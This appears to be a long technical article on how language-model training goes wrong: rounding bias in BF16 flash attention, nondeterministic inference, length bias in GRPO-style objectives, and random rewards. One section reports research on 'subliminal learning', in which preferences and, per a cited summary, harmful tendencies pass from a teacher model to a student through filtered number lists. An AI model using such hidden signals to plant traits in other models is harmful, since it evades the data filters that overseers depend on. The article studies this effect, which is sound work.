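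Bai and colleagues accept that in large models the shape of the loss and the behaviour of v probably act together. Separating their effects would require recording both the curvature of the loss and the rescaled curvature through a spike in a large run. If only the rescaled curvature rises beforehand, v caused the spike, and if both rise together, the shape of the loss did.

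## Rounding errors: derivations tested by changing one operation at a time

For more than two years, people training the language model GPT-2 reported the same failure. With fast attention code and 16-bit numbers, the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. Using slower attention code or 32-bit numbers prevented it. Unlike the spikes in PaLM and OPT, this failure occurs in a model small enough to train many times, so an investigator can change one operation at a time and see whether the loss still explodes. Qiu and Yao searched for the cause this way in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) and derived how the fault they found could ruin a training run.

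### Numbers with seven fraction bits

BF16, the 16-bit format used in these runs, stores a number as a sign, a power of two and a binary fraction with seven digits after the point. It uses eight bits for the power, as the 32-bit format FP32 does, so it covers the same range of sizes. But neighbouring BF16 numbers are much further apart. They differ by 1/64 between 2 and 4, and by 1/32 between 4 and 8. FP32 fits 65,536 times as many numbers into the same intervals.

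When a result falls between two BF16 numbers, the hardware rounds it to the nearer one, or to the one whose last binary digit is 0 if the result is exactly halfway. Su (2025), in *Low-Precision Attention May Suffer from Biased Rounding Errors*, explains that rounding every tie up would make results too large on average, while the even-digit rule rounds about half of them up and half down. To keep errors small, the hardware also adds the products of BF16 numbers in FP32 and rounds only the final sum to BF16.

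### The shortcut in flash attention

Attention uses a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The score for an earlier token j is α(q · kⱼ), where q is the current token's query, kⱼ is token j's key and α is a fixed scale. Softmax turns these scores into weights pⱼ, and the output is the weighted sum of the values vⱼ, o = Σ pⱼvⱼ.

A text of N tokens has on the order of N² attention scores, which take up a lot of memory. Flash attention computes them in blocks and throws them away. It keeps the output and recomputes the scores during the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates gradients.

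Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output o. The slope of the loss with respect to score j is then

pⱼ × (u · vⱼ − δ), where δ = Σ pⱼ(u · vⱼ).

Since o = Σ pⱼvⱼ, δ also equals u · o. Flash attention uses this second formula because it needs only the output the software has already saved. The two formulas agree in exact arithmetic, but the saved output contains a rounding error, which the second formula passes on to δ.

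### Narrowing down the failure

Qiu and Yao trained a GPT-2 with 12 layers, each of which runs 12 attention computations, or heads, in parallel. They recorded the order of the training data in a failed run and reused it in every later run, so that the data could not explain any difference in results. Then they changed the attention code piece by piece.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No tiling, whole score table at once | loss still explodes |
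| Flash attention in layer 2 only | loss still explodes |
| Standard attention in layer 2 only | stable |
| δ from the weights instead of the saved output | stable |
| Attention output in FP32, everything else in BF16 | stable |
| FP32 output for six heads only | stable |

They picked layer 2 because the spectral norm of its attention parameters had risen sharply. (A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) That measurement alone could not show that the fault was in layer 2, because a problem elsewhere in the network might have driven its parameters up. The two swaps tested this by changing the code in that layer. They showed that flash attention there is enough to cause the explosion and that replacing it there is enough to prevent one.

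The six heads also had query matrices with larger norms, between 4.1 and 6.3, while none of the other six exceeded 2.7. Qiu and Yao studied head 8, which had the largest norm.

### How the error reaches the parameters

The substitutions led to a wrong δ, but the errors in it are tiny. The algebra explains how they can matter.

Suppose δ is too large by Δ for some token. The slope for each score j is then too small by pⱼΔ. The gradient of the query is α times the sum of each slope multiplied by its key, so it is wrong by

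−αΔk̄, where k̄ = Σ pⱼkⱼ

is the average key under the attention weights. The layer computes the query by multiplying the token's input vector x by a matrix W. The gradient of W adds up, over all tokens, the query's gradient times x, so its error is

−α Σ Δ k̄xᵀ, summed over the tokens.

Each k̄xᵀ is a rank-one matrix, a table in which every row is a multiple of x. This derivation drops no terms, as long as δ is the only quantity with an error.

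The size of the sum depends on the signs of the errors and on how similar the matrices are. As with the attention fault that Huang and colleagues introduced deliberately, errors that share a sign add up in proportion to their number, while errors with random signs add up only in proportion to the square root of their number. A training step in these runs covers 524,288 tokens, so if all the matrices were the same, a shared sign would make the total about 724 times as large as random signs would. But if the matrices had nothing in common, errors of the same sign would spread over many directions and build up much less in any one of them. The same reasoning applies from one training step to the next.

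Qiu and Yao checked both conditions shortly before the explosion. Heat maps of k̄ and x looked alike across tokens and steps. For example, the rank-one matrices for token 50 at step 6,610 and token 718 at step 6,619 had the same prominent columns, at input features 546 and 678. The running total of Δ stayed positive from step 6,580 to step 6,680. Since training subtracts the gradient, a positive Δ keeps adding the shared matrix to W, which is consistent with the growing norm that had drawn attention to layer 2. The evidence for similarity is weaker than the evidence for the sign because it consists of heat maps from one head, without a numerical measure of similarity.

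### Why the errors share a sign

For token 718, most of the error in δ came from two features of the output, 20 and 29. In both, the gradient u was negative and the saved output was too negative, so the product of the gradient and the output error was positive. It was still unclear why rounding would push the output in one direction.

To avoid overflow, the software subtracts the highest score from every score before exponentiating them, and it divides by the total afterwards. Until that division, the token with the highest score therefore has a weight of exactly 1, as does any token tied with it. Qiu and Yao followed the sum for feature 20 token by token and found that its error jumped at exactly these tokens. Nearly all the values in that feature were negative.

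One of the jumps came from a sum with two large terms, −2.40625 and −2.296875, and a remainder of about −0.00087 from tokens with small weights. The exact total is −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875. The total lies just past their midpoint, −4.703125, so the hardware stores −4.71875, an error of −0.01476.

Without the tiny remainder, the two large terms would add up to −4.703125, exactly halfway between two representable values. The even-digit rule would then round the sum to −4.6875, an error of +0.015625. The remainder makes the sum round in the other direction.

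This happens systematically when weights are exactly 1. Multiplying a BF16 value by 1 leaves it unchanged, so a product between 2 and 4 is still a multiple of 1/64. The sum of two such products is also a multiple of 1/64, but between 4 and 8 BF16 can store only multiples of 1/32, so about half of the sums fall exactly halfway between two storable values. A remainder of the same sign makes all these ties round away from zero. BF16 can store the other sums exactly, so rounding only drops the remainder, which is a much smaller error toward zero. With the remainder from the example, the average error is about 0.007, in the direction away from zero. Weights below 1 usually have several non-zero binary digits, so their products have many more digits and exact ties are rare.

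Su, who worked on the language model Kimi K2, describes the condition as two large numbers and one small one, and points out that attention can easily produce it. Softmax often gives a few tokens weights close to 1 and the rest weights close to, but not exactly, 0.

### A fix that acts only through rounding

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so Qiu and Yao could remove the temporary weights of 1 without changing the attention formula. When a row's maximum score is repeated and positive, their code subtracts β times that maximum, with β between 2 and 8. If the repeated maximum is negative, the code subtracts nothing. With β = 2 and a maximum of 10, the largest temporary weights become e⁻¹⁰, about 0.000045, and the total that the software divides by shrinks by the same factor. A small fixed offset would not work, because all the weights would round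 in the same direction and the bias would return.

With β = 2, GPT-2 small trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion, both with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and with Muon. GPT-2 medium trained for 100,000 steps with AdamW. The fix makes no difference in exact arithmetic, so it can only have worked by changing how numbers round.

It is less clear which rounding effect the change removed, because a stable loss curve is consistent with both proposed explanations. According to Qiu and Yao, training stabilises because no weight is exactly 1 any more. Su thinks the larger subtraction makes the small terms underflow to zero, so that the even-digit rule works again. Underflow needs quite extreme scores, though, because BF16 loses precision only below about 10⁻³⁸. With a maximum of 10 and β = 2, a token's score would have to be below roughly −67 before its weight began to underflow.

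An engineer could have stopped after the substitutions and fixed the failure by computing the attention output in FP32. The substitutions already relied on algebra, because Qiu and Yao swapped two algebraically equivalent formulas for δ. With further algebra, they explained how errors of about 0.01 in an output could add up to a collapse, and they found tied maxima, which they could remove while staying in BF16.

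Qiu and Yao studied one failure in GPT-2 and caution that other architectures, larger models and 8-bit formats need separate work. They also found tied maxima and similar rank-one matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, but do not claim that it would fail.

Su raises the harder objection that training may already have gone wrong by the time the bias appears. The bias appears only once attention has concentrated on a few tokens, and in a healthy small model that Su examined, the largest attention weight averaged less than 0.2. If concentrated attention is a sign of earlier trouble, the fix might stop the loss from exploding but leave a damaged model. In Qiu and Yao's run, ties became more frequent before the loss exploded, which is compatible with both Su's view and the view that the bias causes the failure. The bias also does not explain why, in Kimi K2, Muon was more prone than Adam to runaway attention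 scores.

### The same formula in a second model

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the formula for the gradient error more strictly in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the code. After about 25 billion tokens, the gradient grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than in a matching run with FP32 attention.

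The group froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed only the backward pass of two of its 24 layers in FP32. Every attention output and the loss stayed identical to the last bit, but the typical size of the gradient fell from about 5,350 to 18, so nearly all of it had been rounding error. The formula −αΔk̄ then predicted the error in these layers' query gradients across 127 documents, typically explaining at least 98% of it. This result is much better evidence for the formula than heat maps are.

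The rounding fault behind Δ was different. The code scaled the scores and subtracted the maximum in one instruction with a single rounding, so the highest score did not always become exactly 0, and its temporary weight was not always exactly 1. The algebra from δ to the gradient also applied to the new model, but Qiu and Yao's bit-level explanation did not.

Fixing the instruction stopped the explosion, but the error in the two layers' query gradients was still typically 219% of the gradients' true size. Attention scores in those layers reached tens of thousands, compared with less than 10 in a run with accurate gradients. Training can therefore look stable while its gradients are badly wrong, which weakens any test that relies on the loss curve alone, including Qiu and Yao's.

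Chen and colleagues traced the remaining error with a second derivation. The slopes pⱼ(u · vⱼ − δ) add up to zero because δ is the weighted average of u · vⱼ. Adding the same vector to every key therefore cannot change the query's gradient. But the code rounds each slope to BF16 before multiplying it by its key, and the rounded slopes don't add up to zero. If their sum is ρ, the gradient gains an error of αρk̄, which is large when the keys are large.

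One example has four keys, with slopes 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first slope to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. If all four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate and α is 1/8, the first coordinate of the query's gradient is −24 instead of 0. No repair to the attention output can prevent this, because the error arises later.

The group restored the zero sum by subtracting a suitable multiple of the attention weights. The typical error fell from 219% to 0.34%, training steps took 4.7% longer, and the final loss matched that of FP32 attention.

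They also trained the model with Qiu and Yao's published code, and the loss stalled. When the highest score in a tile is r, subtracting 2r makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it leaves no weight larger than e⁻ʳ. Scores in this model grew so large that whole rows of weights became too small to use in BF16.

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on smaller models. They trained three transformers of 102 million parameters at four times the normal learning rate, and training became unstable. At the peak of one run, the gradient's size was 4,914 with the ordinary backward pass and 4,989 with an FP32 one, so rounding in attention did not cause the instability.

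Developers have since added precautions to their software. Chen and colleagues report that Kimi K3 keeps the attention output in FP32 during training. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes code that follows Qiu and Yao's analysis and computes δ from the weights for the first 128 tokens, where rounding needs particular care.

### One prompt, 80 answers

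Rounding also causes an anomaly in trained models. At temperature zero, a language model picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice the answers vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, tests a popular explanation and replaces it with another.

Both explanations start from the fact that the order of addition affects a rounded sum. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 still gives 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. According to the popular explanation, the order of addition varies because the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He tested this by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, and every result was identical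 to the last bit. The code that runs a language model usually doesn't let the cores add numbers in the order in which they finish.

According to He, the order of addition depends on the number of other users. A server groups requests into batches, and the software divides up long sums according to the batch's size. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but several cores share a sum and combine their partial results when it is small. To check this, He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 terms, which could be as large as a million.

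Such differences are relatively tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

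He then rewrote the three operations that contain long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. For example, for attention over 1,000 tokens, the new code always splits the sum into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The 80 answers by themselves fit both explanations. The fix distinguishes between them because it made only the order of addition constant, while the cores still worked in parallel. But He changed all three operations together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

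A further experiment tested whether these differences matter in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it generated itself. One program usually generates the answers and another does the training, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. With this mismatch uncorrected, the reward collapsed partway through a run on mathematics problems. When He made the two programs agree to the last bit, training went smoothly. Adding a correction term for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

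Keeping the order of addition fixed slows a model down. A test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with ordinary code and 42 with the best fixed-order version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests on a shared server needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and output dropped from 931 tokens a second to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches instead, so that matrix multiplication and attention can use faster standard code.

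Programmers now also use the idea to check new code. In *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a language model writes code for graphics processors, and the code passes only if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in its batch.

*DiFR* (2025) points out that the fix guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software. In mixture-of-experts models, answers can also vary if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens. Other people's requests may then determine which expert handles a given token, so the model performs a different calculation even if the order of addition is fixed.

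## Calculating the effect of one training step: longer answers and transmitted preferences

Even when the loss falls smoothly and the arithmetic is accurate, a model can learn what it should and also pick up a habit that nobody intended. An investigator can differentiate the training objective by hand to calculate which behaviours a single update strengthens.

Let Q be a number that measures the habit, such as the probability of naming a certain animal. A small change d in the parameters changes Q by about ∇Q · d, where ∇Q is the list of Q's slopes and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Gradient descent on a loss L makes the change d = −η∇L, so

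change in Q ≈ −η ∇Q · ∇L.

If the result is positive, the update strengthens the habit. The formula drops terms in η², which are small when the step is small, and it holds only at the current parameters. Both gradients change after the update, so explaining a whole training run this way requires showing separately that the sign stays the same.

### The objective behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a language model that had not first learned to imitate worked solutions. The model writes several answers to a question, software scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason and to check its own work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues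 (2025) suspected that the training objective was partly responsible for the longer answers.

They started from the gradient that the objective ought to have. The goal is a high average reward, J = Σ π(o)R(o), where π(o) is the probability that the model writes answer o, and R(o) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

∇J = Σ π(o) × R(o) × ∇log π(o).

The model samples each answer o with probability π(o), so averaging R(o)∇log π(o) over the sampled answers estimates this gradient. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ∇log π(o) is a sum with one term per token. Each term is weighted by R(o), however long the answer is.

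Subtracting the same number from every reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ π∇log π = ∇1 = 0. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, subtracts the mean reward of a group of answers to the same question. (Each answer's own reward is part of that mean, which only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor.) For G answers, GRPO maximises

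(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ rᵢₜAᵢ, where Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and rᵢₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Aᵢ is the advantage, which is positive for answers that score above the group's average and negative for the others. The full objective also has clipping, which caps how much one update may change a token's probability. At the first step after sampling, every rᵢₜ is 1, so the cap has no effect and the gradient of rᵢₜ equals the gradient of the token's log probability. Each token's weight in the full gradient is therefore Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

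The correct gradient contains neither the division by length nor the division by the standard deviation.

### What the two divisions do

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. For correct answers the weights are positive, so training encourages each token of the short answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one.

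A model with a single decision shows how this changes the length of answers. Suppose the model has made a mistake that it will not repair. It stops at 100 tokens with probability p and otherwise writes on to 1,000. Both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1. Without the division by length, the average push on this decision is

−[p∇log p + (1 − p)∇log(1 − p)] = −∇(p + 1 − p) = 0.

Training has no reason to prefer either length, because the answer is wrong anyway. With the division, the push becomes

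−[0.01 × p∇log p + 0.001 × (1 − p)∇log(1 − p)] = −0.009∇p.

This lowers p, so the model learns to keep writing after a mistake even though continuing has no benefit. If the answer is certain to be right, the push is +0.009∇p, which raises p, so the model learns to stop earlier.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In a group of eight answers with four correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. With only one correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get more influence on the update than they should.

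Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the code, they replaced the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. They then trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each method. With both methods, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, answers kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. The Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers on five mathematics tests were also much shorter than the GRPO model's. A Llama model with three billion parameters gave a similar result.

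The bias explains only part of the growth, since answers also lengthened without it. Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero itself, so it is unknown how much of its growth came from the bias. They did find other reasons to doubt the popular reading. R1-Zero's starting model already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained such self-checks.

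Liu and colleagues read five widely used open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not divide by the answer's length, and found that all five divided by it anyway. Other groups had seen answers lengthen when they trained with PPO, which had looked like independent evidence that longer answers come with better reasoning. Some of this code is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every text fills a window of the same length. An investigator who differentiated only the published PPO formula would have missed the bias, because the programs used a different formula.

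### How large the length bias is

In the one-decision example, every answer that reaches the decision has the same outcome, but in a real group the advantages sum to zero, so the positive and negative pushes balance. If the same parameters control stopping after a mistake and after correct work, the −0.009∇p from wrong answers and the +0.009∇p from right ones can cancel. The bias then changes answer length only to the extent that the model behaves differently after a mistake than after correct work.

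Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue along these lines that the length bias has little effect on GRPO. They did not train with GRPO both with and without the division, so this is an argument and not a measurement. They expect a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer,

s = (current probability of the answer / its probability when written)^(1/|o|).

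Differentiating s brings the exponent 1/|o| down in front, so the gradient is again divided by the answer's length. GSPO also clips whole answers at once, and with the usual settings it discards more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining gradient comes mainly from right answers, and among these the bias favours shorter ones.

The group used each algorithm to train a model that reads pictures and text, keeping other conditions the same. The model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Multiplying each answer's contribution by its length cancels the factor 1/|o|. With this correction, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3,940 tokens per answer instead of 2,611 and scored 14.7% instead of 11.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. Answers also grew longer under plain GSPO once the group added harder mathematics questions, so the training data matter too.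 The same term in the gradient can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on which answers dominate the update.

The Dr. GRPO experiment removed both divisions together, so it can't show which one made the answers longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, changed only the division by the standard deviation. Their models solved Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and earned a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 for a correct one. With the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers lengthened faster early in training and stayed longer. Its final accuracy was also lower, at 60% instead of 85%, though the division didn't reduce the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model.

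To find the cause, Park and colleagues kept the division and ran the training twice more. When they set all negative advantages to zero, answer length developed as it had without the division. When they instead set all positive advantages to zero, length grew as it had with the division, so the negative updates caused the early growth.

Park and colleagues argue that a weak model at first earns rewards of only 0 or 0.1, and dividing by such a small spread makes the advantages up to 20 times larger. Large negative updates then lower the probability of every token in an answer, including the marker that ends it. When an ordinary word becomes less likely, the model usually writes another word instead, but when the end marker becomes less likely, the answer gets longer. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because to first order, better answers in the same group raise the probability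 of the end marker as much as worse ones lower it, provided that they all end in the same way and have the same length. The growth in length must therefore come from differences between the answers or from the combined effect of many large steps, and Park and colleagues do not calculate either.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an odder effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write strings of numbers. A second model trained only on these numbers came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning.

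*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with openly available models, largely following the original procedure. A system prompt tells the "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. The "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally, the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

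Before training, 8.9% of the answers from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves. After the model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, the share rose to as much as 50.4% when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt. It reached 97.9% when both used a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. When the training and testing prompts differed, the share mostly stayed below 20%. Preferences for owls, eagles and cats also transferred, but a preference for dolphins did not.

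Two control experiments by Cloud and colleagues narrow down the cause. In one, they shuffled the numbers across all the replies, which kept every number but destroyed the order. The student then acquired much less of the preference, so a few suggestive numbers cannot explain the effect. In the other, the student was built on a different base model, and the transfer mostly failed. If the numbers contained a message that any model could learn from, the base model should not have mattered, so this result suggested that the explanation lay in the parameters.

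The effect also matters for safety. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026) reports that students of a teacher with harmful tendencies also gave harmful answers, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

### Why imitation cannot lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about such students, and Zhang and Chen (2026) give its core in a few lines in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Teacher and student start with the same parameters θ₀, and training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output on that input then changes by about JΔ.

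The student tries to match the teacher's output on this input. If its loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one step of gradient descent moves it by

δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so a small imitation step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. If Δ was itself a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, then to first order the student's step cannot reduce the student's preference for them. It increases that preference as long as JΔ is not zero, that is, as long as the teacher's change affects the output on that input.

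An example with two parameters, a and b, shows how this happens. Both start at 0. The network's preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training sets the teacher's a to 0.1, so the teacher now writes 0.1. To match the teacher, the student must raise a + b by 0.1. Because a and b affect the output equally, gradient descent raises each to 0.05. The student now writes the same number as the teacher and has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls without any training on owls.

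Now suppose the student's network outputs b − a instead. To match the teacher's 0.1, gradient descent sets b to 0.05 and a to −0.05, so the student's preference for owls falls. In general, the slopes of two different networks do not combine into a square, so the transfer can have either sign. The outputs of two different base models also differ for many reasons unrelated to owls, and most of the student's training goes toward reducing those differences. This is consistent with the failed transfer between base models. But the theorem shows only that a shared start is enough to rule out a step in the wrong direction, not that transfer is impossible without one.

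The experiments with language models do not meet all the theorem's conditions. The student learns from sampled and filtered numbers instead of the teacher's exact outputs. It usually trains with Adam, whose rescaling can change the step's direction enough that the guarantee no longer holds. In the experiment with the animal prompt, the teacher and student have identical parameters, so Δ is zero and their outputs differ only because of the prompt.

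In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt's effect as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal values. Adding such a vector is much like changing a few parameters, so the algebra still roughly applies. They also measured the first step directly and found that, averaged over 1,024 prompts, a gradient step on numbers from a cat-loving teacher pushed the model's internal values slightly further along the cat vector than a step on ordinary numbers did.

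### From the first step to a whole run

The theorem covers one step from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether its conclusion still holds after hundreds of steps. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with one output for each digit and three meaningless spare outputs. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the teacher's initial parameters and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on pictures of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses how, in the same kind of experiment, an update on a noise picture changes the student's prediction for a digit it has never seen.

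Across 100 repetitions, the students classified an average of 55% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. At every step, the researchers compared the gradient of the student's imitation loss with the gradient of its loss on real digits. The angle between them was less than 90 degrees on 78% of the steps, but its average cosine was only 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.6 degrees.

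To test whether such a slight agreement could matter, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the two gradients agreed, they subtracted the part of the imitation gradient that pointed along the digit gradient. The students then learned to match the spare outputs as well as before, but classified only 10% of the digits correctly. In this network, the small first-order effect accounts for almost all of the transfer. Weakening the agreement did not prevent the transfer. When the researchers kept the student's spare outputs near their original values early in training and gradually relaxed this constraint, accuracy still reached 49%.

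The derivation also assumes that the teacher has not moved far. Zhang and Chen increased the learning rate of a similar teacher step by step. At first the students improved, because a larger change in the teacher gives a clearer signal. When the teacher had moved too far, the students got worse again. The slopes in J change along the way, and many different parameter changes can then reproduce the same outputs.

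They also tested how much of a habit passes from teacher to student through ordinary outputs. The teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student matched only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. They used the slopes to calculate what fraction of the teacher's relevant change a student could recover from the digit outputs.

| Student and teacher | Calculated fraction | Student's confusion rate relative to the teacher's |
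|---|---|---|
| Two small convolutional networks | about 0 | about 0 |
| Network with four hidden units | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum circuit | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The calculation ranks the networks correctly but underestimates the transfer in the last two. It also shows how a student can imitate its teacher closely but pick up almost none of the habit, even though both started from the same parameters.

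### Language models that do not share a start

The theorem concerns plain gradient descent on all the parameters, but in large models the effect at first seemed least likely to appear under those conditions. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models of seven or eight billion parameters when they trained all the parameters, and none with plain stochastic gradient descent either. Nief and colleagues also saw the effect disappear when they trained all the parameters. It appeared with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weight matrices and training a small correction to each one. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, for example 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

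Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) have since obtained transfer by training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small openly documented model, with plain stochastic gradient descent. This required a much higher learning rate than Adam, which may explain why others had missed the effect. The earlier failures are consistent with the theorem, which allows for transfer too small to measure.

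Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must share a starting point for the preference to transfer. They measured how much more probable the target animal became in a student than in a control student trained on numbers from a model without the preference. Since weak effects are hard to see, they counted the runs in which the target animal was more probable in the student than in every control.

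| Student and teacher | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

All five results are well above chance. The theorem covers only the first row, because models that saw their pre-training data in a different order no longer have the same weights when the student begins to imitate the teacher. The derivation is consistent with the large drop after the first row but does not explain the small gains in the other rows. Those gains count against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which models the teacher as a random network and concludes that a shared start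 is necessary.

Part of the explanation may be that some of the preference shows in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its reply with each number, then replaced all the numbers in ordinary replies with random draws at those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order but still produced 40 to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models. In the OLMo models they produced only 5 to 36%, which is closer to what Cloud and colleagues found when they shuffled the numbers generated by a larger model.

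The size of the effect also changes during pre-training. Tang and colleagues took saved copies of Pythia from different stages and used each as both teacher and student. Teachers made from early copies acquired a nearly perfect preference for the target animal but passed on very little of it, even though their students started from identical weights. Transfer rose sharply later in pre-training. Copies also differed in whether they were better as teachers or as students. A formula that multiplies a teacher factor by a student factor, with a correction for how close together the copies are, accounts for about 95 to 98% of the variation in transfer. The one-step derivation allows for weak transfer between early copies, because ‖JΔ‖² can be tiny even when the teacher's preference is strong. Measuring that quantity at each stage would show whether it rises when transfer does.

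## Random rewards that improved a model: competing derivations

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally rewards correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used a coin flip to give each answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, a reward of 1 or 0. After 300 training steps, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

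Several groups have tried to explain this from the training algorithm's equations. They started from the same update rule and arrived at different causes.

### Why random rewards should do nothing

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and coin flips treat all answers alike, so each answer's advantage also averages zero. The advantage A is independent of what the answer contains, and the average gradient therefore splits into two factors:

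average of A∇r = (average of A) × (average of ∇r) = 0.

Here r is the token's probability ratio from the GRPO objective.

The fact that most rewarded answers are right can't explain why random rewards help, because most penalised answers are then right too, and the two effects cancel. Shao and colleagues varied the chance of a reward between 0.1% and 70%, and the model always improved, though at different speeds. When no answer earned a reward, all advantages were zero and the model did not change.

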